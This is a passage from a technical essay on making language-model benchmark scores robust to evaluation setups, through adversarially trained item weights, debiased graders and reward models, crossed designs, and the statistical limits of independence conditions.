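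Performance in real use, such as the share of a model's patches that software maintainers accept in the year after its release, is closer to what most readers of a leaderboard care about. But it can't be measured until after they have had to choose a model, and it provides only one label per model. It also depends on the setup, because each company deploys a model with particular tools, prompts and customers. A score trained to predict acceptance rates would favour models that happened to go into good products.

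The average over many setups is easier to obtain. The evaluator runs every training model in every setup and uses each model's average, $t_m$, as the target for all of that model's runs. The score is then trained to predict this average from a single run. *State of What Art?* (2024) argues for evaluating models on many prompts, but someone has to check the setups. Human annotators rejected 10% of the paper's automatically generated instructions for one benchmark and 16% for another.

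This target defines ability as what the benchmark measures on average, so it keeps any error that all the setups share, such as test answers leaked into the training data. It also requires a crossed design, since otherwise the models' averages would include differences between their scaffolds. Still, it is the only one of the three targets that an evaluator can compute for a whole set of models before anyone has to choose a model, so the rest of this section uses it unless an application has better labels.

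### Weighting two blocks of items

The evaluator can enforce invariance to the evaluation setup in the tested model, in a learned representation of its transcripts, in the grader, or in the item weights used for the final score. Using the weights is simplest, and a hypothetical benchmark with two blocks of items illustrates it.

Each block gives an estimate of the same ability $\theta$. The estimate from items A has an error with a standard deviation of 6 points and doesn't react to the setup. The estimate from items B has an error of only 2 points, but the setup adds an effect $\gamma$ with a standard deviation of 4:

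$$S_A = \theta + e_A, \qquad S_B = \theta + \gamma + e_B.$$

If the errors are independent and items A get a weight of $w$, the score is $wS_A + (1-w)S_B$, and its error variance is

$$36w^2 + (4 + 16)(1-w)^2.$$

The variance is smallest when each block's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so $w = 20/(36+20) = 0.36$. The variance of the score is then $36 \times 20/(36+20) = 12.9$, and the typical error, its square root, is 3.6 points. A fully pivotal score can't use items B, so $w = 1$ and the typical error is 6.0. If the evaluator knows $\gamma$, she can subtract it, which leaves items B with a variance of 4. The best $w$ is then $4/(36+4) = 0.1$, the variance is $36 \times 4/(36+4) = 3.6$, and the typical error is 1.9.

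| Score | Weight on A | Weight on B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weighting, setup unknown | 0.36 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| Fully pivotal | 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Setup effect known and subtracted | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.9 |

The pivotal score is less accurate than items B alone, which have a typical error of 4.5 points, including the setup effect. Larger setup effects do not reverse this. If $\gamma$ had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best weighting would still have a typical error of 5.7 points. As long as setups are chosen at random and the evaluator knows how much they vary, making this score fully independent of the setup never makes it more accurate.

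The pivotal score is useful when someone chooses the setup. Suppose a developer knows that a certain scaffold adds 8 points on items B, which is two standard deviations above the average. Reporting a run in that scaffold raises the best-weighted score by 5.1 points but doesn't change the pivotal score. A reader who suspects developers of choosing their setups this way might accept a larger random error to remove the effect of that choice.

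The evaluator can also compromise between the two by minimizing the error variance plus $\lambda$ times the variance that the setup contributes, $16(1-w)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight on items B falls to 0.5. The typical error rises only from 3.6 to 3.7, and the developer's advantage shrinks from 5.1 to 4.0 points. With $\lambda = 10$, the typical error is 5.1 and the advantage is 1.3 points.

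### Training the item weights

A real benchmark doesn't come sorted into stable and unstable items, so training has to find them. Let $x_{msi}$ be 1 if model $m$ gets item $i$ right in setup $s$, and 0 otherwise. The score is a weighted percentage,

$$S_{ms} = 100\sum_i w_i\,x_{msi}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},$$

where training adjusts the numbers $a_i$. This form keeps every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. The adversary $r_\psi$ receives the score and gives a probability for each setup. With $N$ runs, the objective is

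$$\min_a \max_\psi \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m,s}\left[(S_{ms}-t_m)^2 + \lambda\log r_\psi(s \mid S_{ms})\right].$$

The logarithm is the adversary's loss with its sign reversed, as in the physicists' value function. The training loop has six steps:

1. Run every training model in every setup, compute each model's average $t_m$, and give all items equal weight.
2. Draw a batch of runs, compute their scores with the current weights, and pair each score with its setup.
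3. Hold the weights fixed and take one gradient step that lowers the adversary's loss. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has had $K$ updates.
4. Draw a new batch, hold the adversary fixed, and take one gradient step on the $a_i$ that lowers the squared error minus $\lambda$ times the adversary's loss.
5. Return to step 2 until the results on models kept out of the training stop improving.
6. Freeze the weights, and use them to score new models from a single run each.

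If the adversary has learned that high scores tend to come from setup 1, its loss in step 4 rises when the scores from setup 1 fall and the others rise. Items that models solve mostly in setup 1 therefore lose weight, while items that models solve equally often in every setup gain relative weight. The evaluator can also give the adversary $t_m$ so that it detects differences between runs of equally able models. The next section discusses this choice.

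Positive weights can't remove every setup effect. If a tight token budget lowers the success rate on every item by between 2 and 20 points, any positively weighted average of the items falls by at least 2 points. Negative weights could cancel the drop, but the score would then deduct marks for some correct answers. Item weights therefore suit setup choices that help on some items but not on others, and do little about a scaffold that helps on every item.

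Training can also overfit. With 500 item weights and 35 runs, it can probably find weights that, by coincidence, produce scores that match every target and don't reveal the setup, but these weights would fail on the next model. Using one weight per subject or type of task, as in the two-block example, leaves far fewer weights to fit.

Psychometricians screen test items for a similar purpose, but without an adversary. An item shows *differential item functioning* if it favours one group over another of equal ability. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, applied this idea to five benchmarks, with the model's family (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi) as the group. They estimated each model's abilities from its answers, without using the family labels, then measured how much better or worse each family did on each item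 than those abilities predicted. They kept the half of the items with the smallest gaps between families, choosing within each subject and difficulty level to preserve the mix of content. They selected the items using models from one set of owners and ranked models from other owners.

The new overall rankings were close to the old ones, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. But on four of the five benchmarks, the selected items reversed 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other, while random selections of the same size reversed 11% to 25%. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more pairs than random ones did.

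An evaluator could replace the model families with evaluation setups and keep the rest of the procedure. This would be easier to run than the adversarial loop, and she could see exactly which items were dropped. But Zheng and Yang had responses from at least 1,823 models on each benchmark, and nobody has run that many models through a crossed set of scaffolds. The reversals also don't show which order is right. A family may do unusually well on an item because its developers taught their models something real, and a model may do unusually well with a particular scaffold because the scaffold lets it show a skill.

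### The grader

The grader decides whether an answer is right, or how good it is, before any item weights apply. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a language model judge has a scoring bias if it gives systematically different scores to inputs that differ only on the surface. The difference might be a few extra explanatory phrases, an academic-style citation, or a note that earlier reviewers liked the answer. Such a bias can cause a setup effect. If one prompt asks for an explanation and another for a bare answer, a grader biased towards long replies will give higher scores under the first prompt.

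The pivot has to be narrower for the grader than for the item weights. If a setup causes a model to give more wrong answers, a grader can hide that only by marking some wrong answers as right. The grader should therefore give equally correct answers the same marks across setups and preserve differences in correctness. Human-checked correctness is a suitable label for this.

The closest existing case is *reward models*, networks that score the quality of replies and that developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of replies in which people have marked the one they prefer. People tend to prefer longer replies, so reward models learn to score longer replies higher even when the extra length adds nothing.

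In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) removed this preference with a training loop much like the physicists'. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small second network to predict the reward from a reply's length alone. After that they alternated between the two, training each for eight steps at a time. They trained the small network to maximize the correlation between its predictions and the rewards, and the reward model to match human preferences while keeping that correlation close to zero.

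The network predicts the reward from the length, which is the opposite direction from the physics method, where the adversary predicts the nuisance variable from the output. This makes the test weaker, because the network can detect a curved relation between length and average reward but misses differences in how spread out the rewards are at each length.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which reply was better:

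| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred reply is longer | Preferred reply is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ignore length | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, trained to ignore length | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The test pairs favour the ordinary models, since the preferred reply was longer in 58% of them. If pairs with longer and shorter preferred replies counted equally, the new training would raise accuracy by about 1 point for Qwen and 3.5 points for Gemma. A benchmark score has the same problem whenever its training target partly reflects the nuisance variable, because the dependence that the evaluator wants to remove then raises measured accuracy.

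The reward models also selected better replies. When the Qwen model picked the best of eight replies, its length-corrected win rate against a fixed set of replies was 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues caution that people may have good reasons to prefer longer replies, since a thorough explanation takes more words. Length may therefore not be purely a nuisance, and the same question arises for a token budget.

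*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes reward models more robust without an adversary, by adding artificial pairs of replies to the training data. In some pairs, a language model had made one reply better or worse in a single respect, such as factual accuracy. In others, both replies were attached to an unrelated question and labelled a tie, which taught the reward model to ignore whatever differences remained. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, by up to 5.4%, without requiring a list of surface features in advance. An evaluator can create ties more directly, by pairing two correct answers to the same item that were given under different setups.

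*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a signal that measures how well a network can reconstruct the prompt from the reply. The signal scored an original reply higher than a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time. But it was no better than chance at distinguishing replies people preferred from those they rejected, so it can only supplement human preferences. Adding it to training raised one reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%.

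### A representation of the transcript

For agents, the evaluator could train a network to read whole transcripts and compute the score from the network's representation. The evaluator would then train an adversary to recover the scaffold from that representation. The score could reflect details that a list of passes and failures leaves out, such as a sensible plan that ran out of time. However, the adversary would find the scaffold easy to identify at first, because tool names and error messages reveal it almost throughout the transcripts.

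Automatic essay marking is the closest parallel, with the essay in place of the transcript and the essay topic in place of the setup. In *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 12,987 human-marked student essays on eight topics. For each test, they trained on seven topics' essays with their marks and the eighth topic's essays without their marks, then predicted those marks. They fed the essays to BERT, an older language model, but left its weights unchanged and trained only some extra input vectors and the networks that read its output.

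One set of input vectors was common to all topics. The adversary was trained to predict from BERT's representation whether an essay came from a marked topic or the unmarked one, and a gradient reversal layer trained the common vectors to prevent this. A second set of vectors was specific to each topic and was trained without an adversary, so the system could still check whether an essay kept to its subject. The adversary was paired with a simpler task, sorting essays into four levels of quality, because forcing representations to match can change their scale and disrupt the prediction of exact marks.

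The adversary raised average agreement with human markers from 0.575 to 0.594, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on how well an essay was organized rose from 0.485 to 0.531, but agreement on whether it kept to its topic fell from 0.625 to 0.618. Agreement also fell slightly on three of the eight topics. All of these losses were below 0.01, so chance may explain some of them, but the pattern makes sense because an adversary that removes traces of the topic can also remove evidence of abilities that show only in relation to it. Similarly, an adversary applied to an agent's transcript could remove evidence of skill with a particular set of tools.

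Essay marking also has a better label than agent evaluation, because teachers mark the whole performance. To label a transcript, we would need either human marks for that transcript or the model's average score over many setups, and that average is the same for the model's good and bad runs.

Adversarial training can also remove useful information from the part of a representation that the score does not use. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's representation in two and computed the reward from only one part. An adversary was trained to predict human preferences from the other part, and gradient reversal removed information that helped it do so. A separate penalty limited how much information the part used for the reward could hold. To test this, they added a stock opening phrase to 80% of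 the preferred replies in the training data and only 20% of the rejected ones, then made the phrase equally common in both at test time. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on held-out dialogue fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for theirs.

This design does not require a list of nuisance variables, which is useful when nobody knows what a reward model might exploit. However, the adversary is never used to test whether the reward reveals the phrase or the length. An evaluator who has recorded her setups can close that gap by training the adversary to predict those setups directly.

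### The tested model

Finally, someone could train the tested model to give the same answers in every setup, so that the ordinary average needs no correction. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared several non-adversarial ways to make four models less sensitive to prompt wording. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between wording and question, meaning a wording that helped on one question hurt on another. Subtracting a fixed amount for each wording cannot remove such effects.

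The usual remedy is to train on many wordings of each task. But Sadrieh found that for 57% of the model's parameters, at least two wordings called for changes in opposite directions. Two new methods therefore average only the changes that go in the majority direction. If three wordings call for changes of +3, +1 and −2, ordinary training applies the average of all three, about +0.7, while the new methods apply +2. When Sadrieh applied the new methods to all of a model's weights, they nearly halved the variance between wordings with little loss of accuracy. Methods that penalize inconsistent answers did not reliably reduce the variance, because the consistency they taught did not carry over from the training tasks to the test tasks.

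Retraining a model this way helps its developer, because users also get steadier answers. But an evaluator who does it changes the model she is trying to measure, as tree attention also does, and the version people use remains as sensitive as before. She also can't retrain a model whose weights aren't public, and if she retrains the others, the comparison between them depends partly on how well each responded to her training.

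Further training can also make a model more dependent on its setup. *Augur* (2026), a system for predicting reactions to product and policy changes, includes a version of Qwen3-32B trained on the product's exact prompt. The model got 73% of 11 test cases right with that prompt and none right with a generic one, because the training had tied its answer format to the product prompt's wording.

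## Which independence to ask for, and what it costs

In the training loop for item weights, the adversary received only the score, so training enforced independence between score and setup across all runs pooled together. An evaluator could instead require independence among runs of equally able models, or require each model to get the same score in every setup. These requirements can conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can remove real differences between models from the scores.

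### Three demands

Let $S$ be the score, $Z$ the setup and $\theta$ the model's ability. *Overall independence* means that the score has the same distribution in every setup, which is the pivot condition from before.

*Independence given ability* applies this condition to models of equal ability. For every score $s$ and every pair of setups $z$ and $z'$,

$$p(S=s \mid Z=z, \theta) = p(S=s \mid Z=z', \theta).$$

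Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* credits the general definition to Mellenbergh. Louppe and colleagues use a version of it when they show the adversary only background events, which conditions on the class of event instead of ability.

*Per-model invariance* concerns single models. If $S_m(z)$ is the score that model $m$ would get in setup $z$, then

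$$S_m(z) = S_m(z') \quad \text{for every model } m.$$

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines an output as *counterfactually invariant* if it would stay the same when we changed the nuisance variable and left everything else alone. This definition compares a run with another that may never have taken place. Two runs in the same setup can also differ by chance, so an evaluator might use a weaker requirement, that each model's scores have the same distribution in every setup.

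### Strong models in one scaffold, weak models in the other

Suppose the strong models on a leaderboard ran only in scaffold A, the weak ones ran only in scaffold B, and the scaffold had no effect on scores.

| Average score | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models | 80 | No runs |
| Weak models | No runs | 50 |

An adversary that sees a score near 80 will correctly predict A. Training for overall independence can prevent this only by giving both groups the same distribution of scores. It might give every model about 65, which is 15 points too low for the strong models and 15 too high for the weak ones. Or it might score each model relative to the others in its scaffold, so that the best weak model ties with the best strong one. Either way, a real difference of 30 points disappears. *Score‐based tests for parameter instability in ordinal factor models* contrasts differential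 item functioning with *impact*, a real difference in ability between the groups, which is the only one of the two present in this leaderboard.

Independence given ability and per-model invariance would both leave the 30 points unchanged. But an evaluator can't train for either on these records, because an adversary given a model's ability or name can predict the scaffold without using the score. Its loss is zero whatever the score is, so it has no effect on the item weights.

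The score then stays as it was, which is correct only because we assumed that the scaffold has no effect. The same records would also appear if all the models were equally able and the scaffold produced the whole gap. The two explanations differ only in the runs that nobody made:

| Explanation | Models from A, if run in B | Models from B, if run in A |
|---|---|---|
| The models differ and the scaffold has no effect | 80 | 50 |
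| The models are equal and the scaffold accounts for the gap | 50 | 80 |

No choice of adversary, penalty or $\lambda$ can make up for the missing runs, but a crossed design supplies them by running every model in both scaffolds. Each scaffold then has the same mix of strong and weak models, so overall independence no longer requires erasing the difference between strong and weak models.

Real leaderboards are close to the uncrossed case, since 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified each appear in only one scaffold. Bulut adds that teams choose their models and scaffolds together, so the estimated effects of either are not causal. The proposed remedy is to run every new model in one reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold, which requires fewer runs than a full grid.

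The problem is smaller but remains when models and scaffolds are only partly crossed. Say strong models produce 80% of the runs in scaffold A but only 20% of those in scaffold B. With no scaffold effect, scores average 74 in A and 56 in B, so requiring overall independence would still penalize an 18-point gap that reflects real differences between models. The evaluator can correct this by giving more weight to the rarer combinations until both scaffolds have the same mix of models. This requires some runs of both strong and weak models in each scaffold, so it can't be done on the fully separated leaderboard.

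### Two models that trade places

The opposite failure occurs when the adversary is at chance and the score still depends on the setup.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 40 |

Each scaffold produces one 40 and one 60, so the score contains no information about the scaffold. The adversary's loss stays at 1 bit, and overall independence holds exactly. But model 2 leads by 20 points in A and trails by 20 in B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. Someone tosses two fair coins and records only whether they differ. The record gives no information about either coin on its own, but anyone who also knows how one coin landed can work out the other.

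Independence given ability holds too, because both models average 50. Per-model invariance fails, and the remedy is to give the adversary the model's identity as an input. A score of 60 from model 1 can only have come from B, so the adversary's loss falls from 1 bit to zero, which gives training a signal to use. If training can use only the two totals, it has to map 40 and 60 to the same number, so the models tie, which is fair because their averages are equal. If it can use the item results, it can look for items on which each model does equally well in both scaffolds.

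The previous section mentioned a milder option, which is to give the adversary each model's average over the setups, $t_m$. This fails for the two models above because their averages are equal. It works for these three:

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Both scaffolds again produce the same set of scores, but an adversary given the averages can identify the scaffold every time. Giving it the averages therefore helps unless models are tied or nearly tied, which is when a ranking is most fragile. Giving it the models' names is safer, but the adversary can then memorize how each training model behaves, which does not carry over to a new model.

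Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found reversals of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. For example, EPAM's agent beat a scaffold called Agentless when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it when both used GPT-4o, a swing of 15.1 percentage points. Six of the nine interactions they tested remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and they conclude that subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold cannot recover a ranking of models from these submissions. Some of the apparent interaction may come from changes between versions, though. Three submissions that paired EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

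Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that independence conditions alone do not limit how many individual results can change while the overall distribution stays the same, even for a yes-or-no result. Suppose half of all models pass a test in setup A and half pass in setup B. The same half may pass both times, or every model that passes in one setup may fail in the other. If 60% pass in each setup, up to 80% of the results could still change.

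Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if it does not depend on anything the nuisance variable affects. If the setup affects every item, only a constant score is exactly invariant. The result does not rule out a score that changes very little between setups, which is all most evaluators need.

### Ability as a cause of the results

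Whether to ask for overall independence or independence given ability depends partly on what causes what. Veitch and colleagues work out which independence a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. When the label causes the data, as when the rating a film reviewer has in mind shapes what she writes, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance variable among examples with the same label. In other cases the data causes the label, as when people read a review and then vote on whether it is helpful. If a common cause links those votes to the nuisance variable, the prediction must be independent of the nuisance variable overall.

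Benchmark scores are like the film ratings case because a model's ability causes its item results, so the score should be made independent of the setup given ability. This assumes that ability is the only link between a model and the setups it runs in. For example, if evaluators give long-winded models larger token budgets, a score that varies with long-windedness could fail this condition even if it is invariant to the setup.

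Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make predictions more sensitive to the nuisance variable. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to tell from an Amazon review whether the product was clothing, with the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance variable. They used a penalty on dependence instead of an adversary, then measured how much the predictions moved when they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The kind of product shapes the text, so the matching condition is independence given the kind of product. Enforcing it made the predictions steadier, but enforcing overall independence made them more sensitive to the swaps than they were without a penalty. In a second test, with artificial marks on the words "the" and "a", the matching penalty cut the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, while the best result with the other penalty was 2.8%. So enforcing a condition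 on distributions can steady individual predictions in practice, although Fawkes and Evans show that it isn't guaranteed to.

For a grader, the answer causes the label, because a human checker reads the answer before marking it. Per-model invariance to the setup can then make the grader discard information relevant to the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of enthusiastic reviewers, who write longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful reviews. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that useful detail.

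### The price in errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived a lower bound on the error that overall independence causes. They studied fairness, where the nuisance variable is a trait such as gender and the prediction might decide who gets a loan, but the proof applies here unchanged. Suppose a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the true share of correct answers is $p_A = 60\%$ in setup A and $p_B = 40\%$ in setup B. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the grader's error rates in the two setups. If its marks are independent of the setup, it passes the same share $q$ of answers in both.

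In setup A, the share it passes can differ from the true share only through mistakes, and each mistake moves the share by one answer at most. So $e_A \ge |p_A - q|$, and in the same way $e_B \ge |p_B - q|$. Adding these and using the triangle inequality gives

$$e_A + e_B \ge |p_A - q| + |q - p_B| \ge |p_A - p_B|.$$

If 60% of answers are correct in setup A and 40% in setup B, a grader that passes the same share of answers in both has error rates that sum to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one of them is 10% or more. A grader could reach this minimum by passing 50% in each setup, failing one correct answer in six in A and passing one wrong answer in six in B. More data or computing power would not help, because the bound holds for every grader with equal pass rates. Independence given correctness does not force any errors, since a perfect grader satisfies it.

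If the grader is only approximately independent, the minimum falls by the remaining difference between its two pass rates. For example, if a grader passes 55% in A and 45% in B, its errors must sum to at least 10 points.

Zhao and Gordon also used an adversary to train a network that predicts from 1994 US census data whether people earned at least $50,000. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 points. The minimum in the last column is this difference minus the remaining gap in predictions.

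| Weight on the adversary | Gap between predictions for men and women | Sum of the two error rates | Minimum from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

Removing most of the dependence added only two points to the summed error. The ordinary network already made more errors than the bound requires, so it could become less dependent largely by making different errors. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added 6.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. The bound also rises by only 0.4, so the rest of the added error evidently comes from making the adversary too strong.

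*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a matching result for numerical scores. The average absolute errors in the two groups sum to at least the difference between the groups' true averages. On the leaderboard with strong models in A and weak ones in B, the sum is at least 30 points. If all the strong models deserve 80 and all the weak ones 50, giving every model 65 reaches this minimum.

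A crossed design removes this problem when the target depends only on the model, as $t_m$ does. Every setup then contains the same models with the same targets, so the true averages are equal. The score can still lose precision, as it did in the example with two blocks of items. Crossing is not enough for a grader, because a scaffold that really helps models solve more problems leaves the rates at 60% and 40% even when the same models run in both setups. This is another reason to make the grader's marks independent of the setup only among equally correct answers.

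Making a score independent of the setup overall doesn't make it independent of the setup given ability. The two requirements conflict whenever ability and setup are associated. For yes-or-no variables, He and colleagues prove that a score cannot meet both and still be informative. They tested the conflict on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to remove was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. The lung had collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without.

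He and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Removing the tube's overall linear trace from the images' representations cut a linear model's score on the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, down from 0.870. When they removed the trace only within each diagnosis, the linear model scored 0.865 on the diagnosis, and the attacker scored 0.767, almost the same as after the overall removal.

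A nonlinear model lost little in either case, so the harm was mainly to linear models. A weighted sum of item results is also linear, so the warning is relevant to benchmark scores, though how relevant depends on the confounding. On face photographs, where most attributes were only weakly associated, the choice between the two methods made little difference.

### When ability is only estimated

An evaluator who wants independence given ability has only an estimate of ability. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for a noisy estimate can leave a false association. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. In their simulated data for 120 days, the correlation between the two was 0.49. It fell to −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature, but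 only to 0.33 when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings are very noisy measures of temperature, so two days with the same rating can have quite different temperatures. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a false association 92% of the time.

Suppose now that the models in scaffold A have abilities that average 80 and those in B average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The evaluator's estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 5, so 80% of the variance in the estimates within a scaffold is real. Take two models with the same estimate of 65, one from each scaffold. The one from A is probably better than it looks, because 65 is low for its group. If abilities and errors are normal, its expected ability is 68, and that of the model from B is 62. A score that measured true ability perfectly would differ by 6 points between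 them. The adversary would detect this difference and training would remove it, although it is real. In general the false dependence is

$$(1 - r)\,(\bar\theta_A - \bar\theta_B),$$

where $r$ is the share of real variance in the estimates and the bars mark the average ability in each scaffold.

More runs of the same kind do not help, because they only let the adversary detect the 6 points more reliably. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern in significance tests. With 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a measurement reliability of 0.8, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 25% of the time. They also reported that false alarms peak at moderate reliability, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* finds that this peak is an artifact. In the formula above, a better estimate always reduces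 the false dependence, and so does a crossed design, which makes the average abilities equal.

The setup can also bias the ability estimates. If all models are equally able and scaffold A produces the 30-point lead, an evaluator who estimates ability from the same scores will assign the models in A an ability of 80. Among models with equal estimates, the score then appears independent of the scaffold, although the scaffold produced the entire lead. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* warns of the same problem in questionnaires, where matching people on a biased measure makes the check for biased items misleading.

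### Reading the dependence from paired runs

An evaluator who has run every model in every setup can subtract one score from another, so she may not need an adversary at all. For the two models that trade places, the differences between scaffolds are 20 points in one direction and 20 in the other. They average zero, which is why an adversary that sees only scores finds nothing, but each one is plainly visible. The training objective for item weights can use them directly:

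$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m,s}\left[(S_{ms}-t_m)^2 + \lambda\,(S_{ms}-\bar S_m)^2\right],$$

where $\bar S_m$ is the average of model $m$'s weighted scores over the setups. The second term penalizes any movement of a model's score between setups. If it reaches zero, every training model has the same score in every setup, and no adversary could do better than chance on those runs.

This objective is also easier to optimize. The score is a weighted sum, so both terms are quadratic in the weights. If the weights stay positive and sum to 1, a standard solver can find the best ones. It doesn't require alternating updates or tuning a second network. But on the leaderboard where each model ran in one scaffold, the penalty is always zero, because a single run can't differ from its own average.

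A small crossed test, in which every model runs in every scaffold, can show which models are sensitive to which scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 barely changed, and only one of their six comparisons between scaffolds was statistically significant, a difference of 1.7 points for Kimi K3. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two. These differences are easy to see in a table, but an adversary that received only the total scores would have had nine training examples, too few to learn anything useful.

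*When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models on 45 SWE-bench tasks, with four attempts at each. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had their best average results with Codex CLI, and MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 had theirs with OpenCode. The paper also calculates how far the result for each pairing of model and harness departs from the sum of their separate effects, and notes that these figures depend on which models are in the comparison. Raw differences between two runs of the same model don't depend on the other models.

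Paired runs still need repeats within each setup, or the evaluator can't separate the effect of the setup from chance. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found five combinations of model and scaffold with more than one submission, and scores within a combination typically differed by 5.4 points. A difference of that size between two scaffolds would therefore be weak evidence on its own that the scaffold affects the score.

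An adversary remains useful for data that don't reduce to a few differences. Two transcripts by the same model in different scaffolds will differ in thousands of ways, most of them harmless, and penalizing every difference would remove far more than the traces of the scaffold. An adversary also helps with old leaderboard records, because many of the pairs are missing and nobody can rerun withdrawn models.

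## Whether the adversary finds every dependence in the data it sees

When runs are too complicated to compare by subtraction, an evaluator relies on the adversary to detect any remaining traces of the setup in the score. If the trained adversary guesses the setup no better than chance, either the score contains no information about the setup or the adversary has failed to find it. The proof that the ideal solution is a pivot assumes the best possible adversary, which real training may not produce.

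### What the adversary's loss can prove

Recall that the adversary's average loss $L_r$ equals the conditional entropy $H(Z \mid S)$ plus a divergence that is never negative. Hence

$$H(Z) - L_r \;\le\; H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = I(Z;S).$$

The evaluator can measure the left side, but it is only a lower bound on the right side, which is the *leakage*, the information about the setup that remains in the score. With two equally common setups, an adversary's loss of 0.9 bits means that the score leaks at least 0.1 bits, while a loss of 1 bit means only that it leaks at least zero bits, which is true of every score. To call a score safe, she would need a small upper bound on the leakage, and one adversary's failure can't provide it. Accuracy also gives only a lower bound, because the best possible adversary is at least as accurate as any she has tried.

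Even the lower bound requires fresh data, because the inequality holds for the average loss over all the runs that could occur. On its own training runs, an adversary can memorize which run came from which setup and reach a loss below $H(Z \mid S)$, which makes a clean score appear to leak information about the setup.

Even good attackers can miss much of the information in the data they see. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained attackers to tell toxic prompts from harmless ones using the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. These attackers were right 86.8% of the time. After a published method called MiMiC had adjusted the states, newly trained attackers were right only 71.3% of the time. But MiMiC only multiplies the states by a matrix and adds a constant, and anyone who knows the formula can reverse it, so it can't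 have removed any information. When Simai and colleagues reversed it, the attackers' accuracy rose to 84.9%.

### Why an adversary misses a dependence

One cause is limited capacity. In the earlier example, where setup A always scores 60 and setup B scores 50 or 70, an adversary might only be able to predict a probability that steadily rises or falls with the score. Its best prediction is then 50–50 everywhere, so its loss is 1 bit and the measured leakage is zero, although the true leakage is 1 bit. A slightly larger network would easily learn the pattern.

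He, Li and colleagues measured this effect on face photographs. They used LEACE, which makes the average representation the same for photographs with and without a given attribute. On new photographs, a linear attacker scored 0.538 to 0.554, where 0.5 is guessing, while a small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903. The ranges cover four image models, with each model's score averaged over 85 pairs of attributes.

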